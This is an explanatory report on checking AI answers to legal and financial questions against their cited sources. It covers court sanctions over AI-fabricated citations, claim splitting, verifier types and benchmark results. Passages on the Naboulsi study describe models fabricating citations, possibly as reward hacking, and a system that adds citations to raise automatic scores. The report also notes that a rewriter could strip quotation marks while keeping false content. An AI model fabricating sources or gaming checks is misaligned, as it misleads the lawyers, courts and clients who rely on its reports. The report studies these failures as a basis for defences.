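# Citation-grounded verification of AI answers to legal and financial questions

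## What it means to check an answer against its sources

Citation-grounded verification checks an AI system's answer against the documents it cites. The systems covered here are large language models (LLMs) that answer legal and financial questions. An LLM can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and the material it invents is usually called hallucination. One remedy is to give the model documents, require it to cite them, and then check in a second step whether each cited document supports what the answer attributes to it. The system can then rewrite, flag or withhold any claim that fails.

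A criminal appeal from Kentucky shows what can happen without that second step. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, put aside the merits of a sentencing dispute to deal with the defendant's lawyer, Steven Howe. On Howe's instructions, a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research service Westlaw. Howe had then spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. The judges grew suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them.

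The sources were genuine. The dispute concerned a role enhancement, an increase in the sentencing calculation for a defendant who led others in the crime. The brief relied on an earlier decision, *United States v. Washington*, as a case in which the court had reversed such an enhancement, but the court had upheld it. The judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal, and sent their opinion to the Kentucky bar and to their chief judge, who would consider disciplinary proceedings.

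Financial answers go wrong in a similar way. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One question was about a company's revenue by region over two years. The model's answer gave the correct percentages, 70% and 65%, but swapped the years, so a fall between 2022 and 2023 became a rise. Searching the filings for the two percentages would not have caught this error, just as checking that the cited cases exist would not have caught the problem in Howe's brief.

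### Passages, claims and support

An LLM on its own answers from patterns it learned in training, which leaves the reader no documents to check the answer against. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) provides them by fetching documents relevant to the question and giving them to the model to answer from. Varun Magesh and colleagues still found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use RAG (2025 figures, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

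A passage, the unit of retrieval, is a stretch of text or a table cell from a source document. A citation points from part of an answer to a passage. Passages vary greatly in size, which affects how long a reader needs to check a citation. Jiang and colleagues cut 2,472 filings into 15,311 pieces averaging 2,649 words, so checking a citation to one of them takes about ten minutes' reading. The verification system for financial answers described in *FinGround* (2026) instead cites single paragraphs and table cells.

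A claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be checked on its own. A sentence often contains several claims. For example, "Revenue rose 25% to $100 million in 2023" contains an amount, a growth rate and a year, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right.

A passage supports a claim if a careful reader would accept that it states or implies the claim. The definition includes implied claims because good answers paraphrase and calculate. For example, a table showing revenue of $80 million one year and $100 million the next supports a claim of 25% growth, even though the figure 25 doesn't appear in the table. The program or model that makes this judgement is called the verifier. Agreement between an answer and its sources is called faithfulness, which is different from truth.

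### Truth, support and use

Three questions about a cited claim are easily confused: whether the claim is true, whether the cited passage supports it, and whether the model used that passage when writing it.

Whether a source supports an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true. Suppose a company's annual report gives its 2023 revenue as $410 million, and the company later finds an accounting error and restates the figure as $395 million. The original report fully supports an answer of $410 million, even though that figure is false. If the model answers $395 million and cites the same report, the answer is true but the report doesn't support it. The model might also have learned the $410 million figure in training and cited the annual report only because such figures usually come from there, so a correct citation doesn't show how the model produced the answer.

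Verification mainly checks whether the cited passage supports the claim, because this requires only the claim and the passage, and the verifier has both. To establish that the claim is true, the verifier would also have to know that the document is accurate and that nothing has superseded it. To establish that the model used the passage to produce its answer, someone would have to investigate the model itself, for example by removing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

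How strongly a document's support shows that a claim is true therefore depends on the document and the question. A court's 2013 opinion is the authority on what the court decided that year, so a claim about the decision that the opinion supports is almost certainly true. The same opinion may be misleading about the law today, since a later court may have overruled it. A company's filing is likewise the authority on what the company reported, which is usually but not always what it earned.

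The judges in *Farris* carried out a support check by hand. They ordered Howe to provide a copy of every authority cited in the briefs, taken from one of the two main legal databases, with an account of any discrepancy between the authority and the brief. Automated verification is meant to do that work before filing.

### From question to decision

The brief's treatment of *Washington* is a good example to follow through the process. According to the brief, the court hearing the case had itself reversed role enhancements on similar facts, and had held in *Washington* that "simply facilitating the offense" without decision-making authority was insufficient.

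Retrieval comes first. A system asked for authority on role enhancements searches a collection of opinions and should return the relevant pages of *Washington*, but this step is unreliable. When Jiang and colleagues had four models work from five retrieved passages, accuracy stayed below 27% on every type of question. When they supplied the correct passages instead, the best scores across a wider set of models were 57% on questions about a single filing and about 44% on questions that compared companies or years. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better. If retrieval misses the right passage, however, a verifier can at most report that none of the retrieved passages supports the claim.

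The model then drafts an answer with citations, and another step splits the draft into claims. The lines about *Washington* contain at least four claims: that the decision exists at the place cited, that the court reversed an enhancement, that the opinion contains the quoted words, and that its facts resemble those of Farris's case.

Next the verifier judges each of the four claims, which require different kinds of checks. A database lookup confirms that the decision exists. A text search finds no match for the quotation. To check the supposed reversal, the verifier has to read the opinion and work out what the court did with the enhancement, and the passage directly contradicts the claim. Whether the facts are similar is a matter of legal judgement, on which two competent lawyers might differ. For financial answers, *FinGround* sorts claims into six types (numerical, temporal, entity-attribute,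 comparative, regulatory and computational) and uses a different check for each. For example, it redoes the arithmetic behind a computed figure.

Once the claims have been checked, the system accepts the answer if every claim passes. If some fail, it can start a regeneration round, in which the model rewrites all or part of the answer and the verifier checks the result. *FinGround* rewrites only the text that failed and reports 93.2% faithfulness for the rewritten claims, so roughly one in fifteen still conflicts with the evidence. The system can also refuse, either by withholding the answer or by passing it to a person with the doubtful claims marked.

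A careless system can do harm when it rewrites a claim that failed a check. An accurate correction of the claim about *Washington* would read "the court upheld the enhancement", which is faithful to the opinion but damages the client's argument. It is much easier to remove only the text that triggered the check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who did this in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The day after opposing counsel pointed out that quotations in an AI-revised brief were fabricated, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. An automated rewriter could easily learn to do the same if its output were tested only by searching for the quoted words.

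### Why law and finance are demanding settings

Professionals in both fields are personally responsible for what they submit. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Farris* that the duty to verify citations and propositions applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", and that citing real cases did not absolve Howe. Lawyers remain responsible when they delegate the check. According to Brinsa, the lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Other penalties have been much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions on a lawyer and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who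 had uncovered his AI use.

Damien Charlotin's online catalogue, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the best-known count of such incidents. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. The catalogue itself listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November.

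The total is still rising, but new cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and doubts that the overall number is large, all things considered. The most recent figures may be incomplete, because the catalogue seems to add many decisions late. The four figures sum to 1,390, while the total grew by 1,622 over roughly the same period, so about two hundred of the additions were probably older decisions.

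The catalogue's count can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed without challenge. It also includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the US entries in October 2026 and found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. A smaller British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached a hundred suspected and confirmed cases in October. Days later, Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the Crown Prosecution Service had again cited a fictitious authority, though the court decided it made no difference to the outcome.

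Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) ranks fabricated citations as the most common type of incident and lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent types. All three appeared in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another 2026 Sixth Circuit decision. According to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, counsel had supplied more than two dozen fake citations, others that lacked the quoted language, and others that did not support the point. A lookup in a case database catches fabricated citations, but a person or a program has to read the opinion to catch false quotations and misrepresented precedents.

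For US brokerage firms, the warning has come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them. The foreword to FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists trends in generative AI among the new and updated topics. FINRA offers these topics to help firms identify emerging risks and put controls in place. Dewan, in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats*, notes that the report's risks for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, include hallucinations.

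Verification is feasible in law and finance because the authoritative documents exist and are open to inspection. Few other subjects have such definite sources to check against. Courts publish their opinions, and lawyers cite them down to the page, so the judges in *Farris* could settle what *Washington* had decided by turning to pages 983 and 984. Jiang and colleagues drew every filing in their test from the SEC's public database.

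Checking is difficult because small differences in those documents change the answer. Howe's brief also cited *United States v. Anthony* as a decision that vacated a role enhancement. The court did vacate one, but on a narrow point about counting method, and the defendant had conceded that he directed and supervised others. A verifier that only matched the word "vacated" would have approved the citation, although the case had no bearing on Farris's appeal. Companies and years are similarly easy to confuse in financial documents, even for people. Jiang and colleagues tested human experts, who correctly answered 92% of questions about a single filing, 86% of those that followed one company across several years, and 83% of those that compared different companies.

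## Splitting an answer into claims and tying each to a passage

A verifier checks each claim in a list against the passage or passages cited for it. To build the list, a program has to decide where each claim begins and ends and which citations go with it. Mistakes at this stage can look like mistakes in the answer.

### Sentences and atomic claims

The simplest approach treats each sentence as one claim, but when only part of a sentence is right, any single verdict on it is partly wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and compared the results with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported material.

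Their remedy was the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. A biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source collection supports:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $A_y$ is its list of atomic facts and $C$ is the collection. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%.

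The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the collection supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the sources don't contradict one another. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly satisfy these assumptions. Case law does not satisfy them, because lawyers argue about what an opinion held, the outcome of an appeal matters more than the date of the hearing, and courts disagree with each other.

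Lawyers seem to check answers piece by piece. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports a study in which four lawyers explained how they review a legal answer. They described mentally splitting it into assertions as they read, or working from the citation linked to each assertion.

Different programs split the same text into claims differently. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. The percentage of claims found to be unsupported therefore depends partly on how the program splits the text. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the retrieved documents failed to support 8% to 29% of the claims in AI answers about Canadian case law. A different splitting program might have changed both figures.

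Finer splitting doesn't reliably make the verifier more accurate either. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into atomic facts left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged and gave mixed results for smaller specialised verifiers, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise describes gains that vary with input length and verifier strength. A better reason to split is that it shows which part of a sentence failed, so the system can repair only that part.

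### Conditions and exceptions

Legal rules are easy to damage by splitting. Suppose a statute provides, and an answer correctly repeats, that "a tenant may withhold rent if the landlord has not made a repair within 30 days of written notice, unless the tenant caused the damage". A careless splitter might produce three claims:

- A tenant may withhold rent.
- The landlord has not made a repair within 30 days of written notice.
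- The tenant caused the damage.

The statute states none of these claims. The first is far too broad, and the other two turn a condition and an exception into allegations about a particular landlord and tenant. A strict verifier would reject all three, even though the answer was right. A lenient one would pass the first because its words appear in the statute, and would still pass it if the answer had got the exception wrong.

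*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties that an atomic claim should have. It should be indivisible, keep the meaning of the original, be worth verifying, and make sense without its context. The first two conflict in the tenant sentence, because splitting it as finely as possible changes its meaning.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes a compromise that keeps a core claim and attaches its qualifiers to it. The core here would be "a tenant may withhold rent", with the 30-day condition and the exception for damage as two qualifiers. The verifier reads all three together but can mark any one of them as wrong. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, with the largest Qwen model as verifier, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for a method that keeps modifiers inside the sentence and 0.085 for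 one that splits everything into simple triples. The gain is small, and the biographies contain few conditions of the legal kind.

Two features of the method would cause problems for legal answers. First, each qualifier counts as one unit in the score, so an answer that wrongly gave the notice period as 14 days would still get two of its three units right, even though a tenant who acted on it could breach the lease. A system that checks legal answers would do better to use the split to find the error and then mark the whole rule wrong. Second, qualifiers attach only to the core claim, not to each other, whereas statutes often contain exceptions to exceptions.

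Other fixes keep more of the original sentence's context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) scores each piece of evidence against the full claim instead of the fragment used to retrieve it. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to identify how the parts of a sentence relate before splitting them, and lets it reply that a sentence can't stand alone.

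None of this helps if the answer omits the exception from the start. For example, "A tenant may withhold rent if the landlord has not made a repair within 30 days of written notice" closely matches most of the statute but leaves out the exception for damage the tenant caused, so it is bad advice for a tenant who broke the window. *The Warrant Gap* uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that looks supportive until a missing condition defeats it, but its method doesn't solve the problem.

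### Citing during and after writing

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes three ways of attaching citations to claims. The model can cite inline as it writes the answer, but it may then miss a relevant source. It can select passages first and write only from those, but then a poor selection affects the whole answer. Or it can write the answer first and have a separate step find sources, which may attach a citation to a claim that was already wrong.

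*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and last of these using eight methods and four datasets. Two human raters checked 100 examples for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources properly supported every claim in 69% of answers when the model cited as it wrote, and in 78% when citations were added afterwards. The rate of citations that were invented or pointed outside the reference collection was 41% and 37% respectively.

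Whether a method cited during writing or afterwards mattered more on some datasets than on others. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the most elaborate method of citing afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, while the most elaborate method of citing during writing included 37%. On FEVER, a set of short factual claims, the latter method scored 94% for citation correctness, which combines precision and recall, but included only 27% of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored about three quarters on both measures. The 27% is hard to interpret because the paper defines that measure in almost the same words as recall, on which the same method scored 88%.

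Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work, but a nine-point difference is weak evidence for this. Nearly every method ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the averages include methods with no retrieval at all. Adding retrieval often mattered more than when the model cited. On FEVER, it raised citation correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited as it wrote. Citing afterwards is also a particular risk in law, because searching for authority to back a finished sentence tends to turn up cases that sound right. Such a search could easily return *Anthony*, the decision cited in Howe's brief, which had vacated a role enhancement on an unrelated ground.

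### Checks that need no model

An ordinary program can do the first checks on a citation, starting with whether the marker points to a passage the system retrieved. Models sometimes garble the format, so the program may have to tidy it first. The one in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a system that writes fact-checking articles, repairs mismatched brackets and nested markers. If an article mentions a source file without citing it, the program also adds a citation at the end of the article, where it isn't tied to any claim. The paper describes this processing as designed to improve the automatic scores.

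When the citation is a number, the program looks it up in the list of supplied sources. It can look up a pointer to a table cell in the same way. When the citation is an author and year, the program can check that the pair appears in the supplied bibliography, as the system in *GRASP* (2026) does when it drafts surveys of academic literature. That system also corrects pairs that don't match, but flagging them would be safer in legal work, since a correction may give the claim a real source that nobody has compared with it. A match shows that the system had the document, but confirming that a cited case exists requires an outside database.

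If the citation includes a quotation, the program can also search the passage for it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of quotations in answers to clinical questions, accepts three kinds of match. An exact match is identical character for character. A normalised match ignores differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and the like. An elided match allows an ellipsis if the fragments around it appear in the same order in the source and at least two of them have ten or more characters.

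The third rule would be dangerous in law, because it would accept "a tenant may … withhold rent" as a quotation from a statute that said "a tenant may not under any circumstances withhold rent". Exact matching isn't safe either, because it would accept a quotation of the earlier statute that stopped just before "unless".

The program must also decide which claim each marker belongs to. Zhang and colleagues assign a marker only to the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, so under this rule only 49.6% of its claims had a citation. Assigning each marker to the three claims before it raised the figure to 83.5%, but risked pairing claims with unrelated passages.

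### When a quotation supports only part of a claim

Zhang and colleagues had a model write 222 questions from particular subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, so that the guidelines would contain the answers. Another model chose the relevant sections for each question, and fourteen models from six companies answered from those sections. Each had to follow every clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation. A program checked the quotations' wording, and an AI judge, which was given only the question, the claim and its quotations, rated how much of the claim the quotations supported.

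Most models quoted accurately. Far fewer quoted enough to support the whole claim, as these results for seven of the fourteen show.

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Including claims completed from text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
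| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The usual fault was a detail that wasn't in the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about daily low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". Its quotation contained the recommendation to counsel and the dose, but not when to start.

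For partly supported claims with this fault, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge search the sections the model had read for the missing evidence. The judge found a verbatim passage for 87.0% to 97.8% of these claims, depending on the model, including 316 of 345 for Claude Opus 5. These rates may be somewhat high, because a program confirmed that each new passage was verbatim but no second judgement confirmed that it supplied the missing evidence. The rates also exclude claims with no usable quotation, which is why the weakest models stay low in the last column.

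Part of the shortfall came from the set-up. The original prompt asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for one that supported every point in the claim, full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. They also judged whole sentences, which puts long ones at a disadvantage. Quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims in sentences of fewer than 25 words, but only 28% in sentences of 35 or more. Length isn't the only factor, since GPT-5.4 did better at every length.

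### Good answers with bad citations

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes response failure, where the sources don't support the answer, from citation failure, where the sources support the answer but the model cites too little of the evidence. One example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure. Answering "28 March 2004" but citing only the second document is a citation failure, because a reader would still need to confirm that Kinshasa is the capital.

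One study tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored citations separately for the questions each model got right. When one document was enough, all but the smallest models cited it almost every time. When the answer depended on a chain of documents, GPT-5.2, the best performer, cited 87% of the evidence behind its correct answers, and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49%. Models tended to cite the document containing the final answer and omit the earlier steps.

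Legal and financial answers often depend on such chains. A filing deadline may depend on a rule that sets the period and an order that starts it running, so a claim about the deadline must be paired with both documents. A verifier shown only the rule would reject a correct date because it couldn't tell it from an invented one. The correct date only needs its missing source, while an invented date needs rewriting. The clinical results suggest that, for the stronger models, missing evidence was the more common problem.

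### Citations written from memory

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined what models cite when they have no retrieved documents. The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine, including some about works that don't exist. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses in advance and tested twelve openly available versions of three models, later adding three more versions. The versions ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants, which had also gone through later training stages called post-training.

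Among post-trained versions, 34.2% of answers to a plain question contained at least one fabricated citation. The figure rose to 73.7% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was about 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. For the three original base models, the figure fell from 9.0% to 0.8% when the prompt asked for citations, but they seldom cited anything. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations. The difference between base and post-trained models appeared in all three subjects, including case law.

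Most of the increase in fabricated citations came at the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. After that stage, the odds of a fabricated citation were about ten times those of the base model. They reached about seventeen times after the next stage and rose no further. Naboulsi asked whether this was reward hacking, meaning that training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced whether or not the sources existed. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, almost entirely because they cited more. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about obscure real works, and it didn't. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since models that were only following the instruction to cite could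 produce the same results.

The percentages are approximate. In a check of 150 citations against Naboulsi's own labels, the automated process caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it flagged were fabricated. The study included no closed commercial models, so it doesn't show how often current legal products would invent a case.

The clinical models, which were given the guidelines, generally supported their claims better when the prompt required fuller quotations. Naboulsi's post-trained models had no documents, and asking them for citations made them fabricate more. A legal or financial system should therefore retrieve its documents before it asks for citations, and treat any citation from memory as unverified until someone checks it.

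## Judging whether a passage supports a claim

Verifiers range from programs that only count shared words to LLMs capable of writing the answer. Different verifiers make different mistakes, so the choice of verifier affects which claims fail and how faithful a system appears to be.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers measure word overlap between a claim and the passage cited for it. Suppose a company's annual report contains the sentence "The company is not liable for its subsidiary's debts", and an answer cites it for the claim "The company is liable for its subsidiary's debts". All eight words of the claim appear in the passage, so its overlap is 100%, although the passage contradicts it. A fair paraphrase, "Creditors of the subsidiary cannot collect from its parent company", shares only three of its ten words with the passage. Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase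 would also accept the false claim.

Embedding similarity depends less on exact wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The paraphrase would score much better this way. But the false claim would also score well, because it concerns the same company and the same debts as the passage, and a missing "not" usually changes the numbers only slightly. A high score therefore shows that the passage is on the right subject, but a passage that contradicts the claim can score high too.

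The problem also appears in real texts. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured word overlap between scientific claims and passages that human annotators had labelled as supporting or refuting them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. Word matching is much better at finding candidate passages, and in another of their tests it ranked the right one first 69% of the time.

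Entailment models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The passage goes in as the first text and the claim as the second. Because the training pairs include negations, a good entailment model should recognise that the sentence about the subsidiary contradicts the claim.

These models tend to reject claims when some of the evidence is missing. Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki (2025), in *CiteVerifier*, tested TRUE, a widely used model, on answers that often needed two documents. TRUE accepted 92% of the correct claims when it received all the cited documents together, but only 39% when it received them one at a time. Most of the rejections in the second case were reasonable, since a single document rarely contained everything in the claim. The 92% is probably an overestimate, because Wojtasik and colleagues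 had used TRUE to filter the answers before choosing the test examples.

Other small models are trained specifically to check claims against documents. *MiniCheck* trained its models on realistic errors written by GPT-4. The best of them had 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and matched GPT-4's accuracy. For each claim, the model returns a label and the probability that the document supports the claim. In an example from the *MiniCheck* code, one claim gets the label 1, for supported, with a probability of 0.98, and another gets the label 0, for unsupported, with a probability of 0.007. Wojtasik and colleagues trained an even smaller model, with 355 million parameters, to recognise documents that support only part of a claim. On the same set of individual documents, it accepted 80% and TRUE accepted 39%.

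A general LLM can also act as the judge without special training, using a prompt that contains the claim, the passage and instructions. One such prompt, in Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, suggests putting "according to the citation" before the claim and checking whether it would still be accurate. LLM judges can follow detailed instructions and explain their verdicts, but they cost more to run.

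In 2026 several companies released decision models, a cheaper alternative that answers a fixed question with a probability and writes no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking a thousand claims at about 5 cents with a decision model called Jev and $8.93 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Verdict scales

Verifiers also differ in the verdicts they can return. A two-way scale has only "supported" and "not supported". Entailment models typically use a three-way scale of "supported", "refuted" and "not found". Many human assessments use a graded scale of "full", "partial" and "no support". The table applies all three scales to the claim "Revenue rose 25% to $100 million in 2023".

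| What the passage contains | Two-way | Three-way | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $100 million in 2023, up 25% | Supported | Supported | Full |
| Revenue of $100 million in 2023, no growth rate or earlier figure | Not supported | Not found | Partial |
| Revenue of $100 million in 2023, up 20% | Not supported | Refuted | Partial |
| A description of the company's offices | Not supported | Not found | None |

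One of the middle two rows needs a missing source added, and the other needs its growth rate corrected. The graded scale labels both "partial", and the two-way scale gives both the same label as a citation to an irrelevant page. To repair its answers, a system therefore has to check both how much of the claim the passage covers and whether anything in the passage contradicts it.

Researchers treat partial support in different ways. Do Rosario and Atef told their verifiers to mark a claim unsupported if any material part was missing or wrong. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) lets the judge label a passage as partial evidence, but counts a claim as refuted if any part of it is refuted. Thakur and colleagues gave partial support half the credit of full support. Half credit is reasonable for comparing search systems, but not for accepting a legal rule with one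 wrong detail, such as the 14-day notice period in the tenancy example.

People also find partial support hard to judge. Thakur and colleagues compared human assessors with GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of answer sentences and cited passages. They gave the same grade 56% of the time. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of pairs and GPT-4o for 18%, while GPT-4o chose "partial" more often. For example, one answer sentence described Taylor Swift as having become "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices, and the cited passage quoted a source calling her "way less naive" after a break-up. GPT-4o graded this as partial support and the assessor graded it as no support.

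On a separate set of pairs, the assessors could see GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may reflect deference to GPT-4o. But when another person judged 537 pairs independently, their judgments agreed more closely with GPT-4o's (0.27) than with the original assessors' (0.07). Both scores are weak on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

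The three-way scale is useful for legal claims because LLMs can be worse at rejecting claims a source doesn't address than claims it contradicts. A two-way scale would combine these errors. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used an LLM to write short descriptions of 85 decisions by New York's highest court, then to alter them so that the opinion either contradicted them or didn't address them. Seven LLMs judged the resulting 3,396 claims, given the full opinion each time. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of those the opinion didn't address. The hardest claims to judge were those that mentioned a plausible precedent the opinion never cited.

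The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 97% accurate, though it had probably also written the claims. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the claims that the opinion didn't address.

Some of these errors are debatable. One opinion upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law without describing the offence. The claim correctly described it as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Most of the models accepted the claim, and Demir and Canbaz counted that as a mistake because the description came from the models' legal knowledge instead of the opinion. Many lawyers would also accept the claim. It would be safest to add a citation to the statute so that a reader could check the description.

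### Comparing verifiers inside one system

In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of verifier affects the final answer. Their system drafts an answer from five retrieved passages and removes any statement that the verifier rejects. It then extracts further evidence from each passage, checks that evidence in the same way, and combines everything that passed into the final answer.

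In a test of the system on 200 questions, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers, and three different models checked them. Citation precision is the share of citations whose passage supports the claim, and citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited passages.

| Verifier | Answer correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, the entailment model | 36.9% | 84.9% | 75.7% |
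| Llama 3 8B, checking its own statements | 35.8% | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger LLM | 37.0% | 82.8% | 75.9% |

Llama, which was checking its own answers, was the worst of the three checkers. But it was also a weak model, and the experiment didn't include a strong model checking its own answers or a different weak model checking Llama's, so the result doesn't show that models in general are bad at checking their own work. TRUE and DeepSeek-R1 performed almost equally, so Qian and colleagues recommend TRUE, which is much cheaper to run.

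In a test on the full set of 948 questions, removing verification altogether lowered citation recall from 81.1% to 71.0% and precision from 74.6% to 67.0%. Verification therefore improved the match between answers and sources, but it had almost no effect on answer correctness, which was 41.63% with it and 41.59% without it.

Even the improvement in citations may be smaller than it looks. Qian and colleagues took their citation measures from ALCE, a benchmark that, as Wojtasik and colleagues explain, uses TRUE to decide whether a passage supports a claim. If the same model both filtered the statements and scored the results, it would naturally tend to score the statements it had kept as supported, which would also have given TRUE an advantage over DeepSeek-R1 in the comparison. A fairer test would use human judgements, or at least a different verifier, to score the final answers.

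### Five verifiers, one set of answers

In July 2026, Goo and colleagues published a direct test of how much the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the verifier. Four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families answered questions that required several scientific papers. The models answered with the prompts of two published research assistants, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and also without either. The researchers kept the retrieved passages fixed and ran five verifiers on the same answers.

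The most lenient verifier marked about 3% of citations as unsupported in the bare version, while the strictest marked roughly 14% to 18%. On the same answers, the highest rate was three to six times the lowest.

To see why, Goo and colleagues also ran the verifiers on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a scientific dataset with human labels. Recall in this table is the share of supported claims a verifier accepted, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims it rejected.

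| Verifier | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained on attribution | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own citation checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit for RAG | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore's figures come from the same pairs that Goo and colleagues used to choose its prompt. On 802 new pairs, it had 94% recall and 48% specificity, so it accepted 52% of the unsupported claims.

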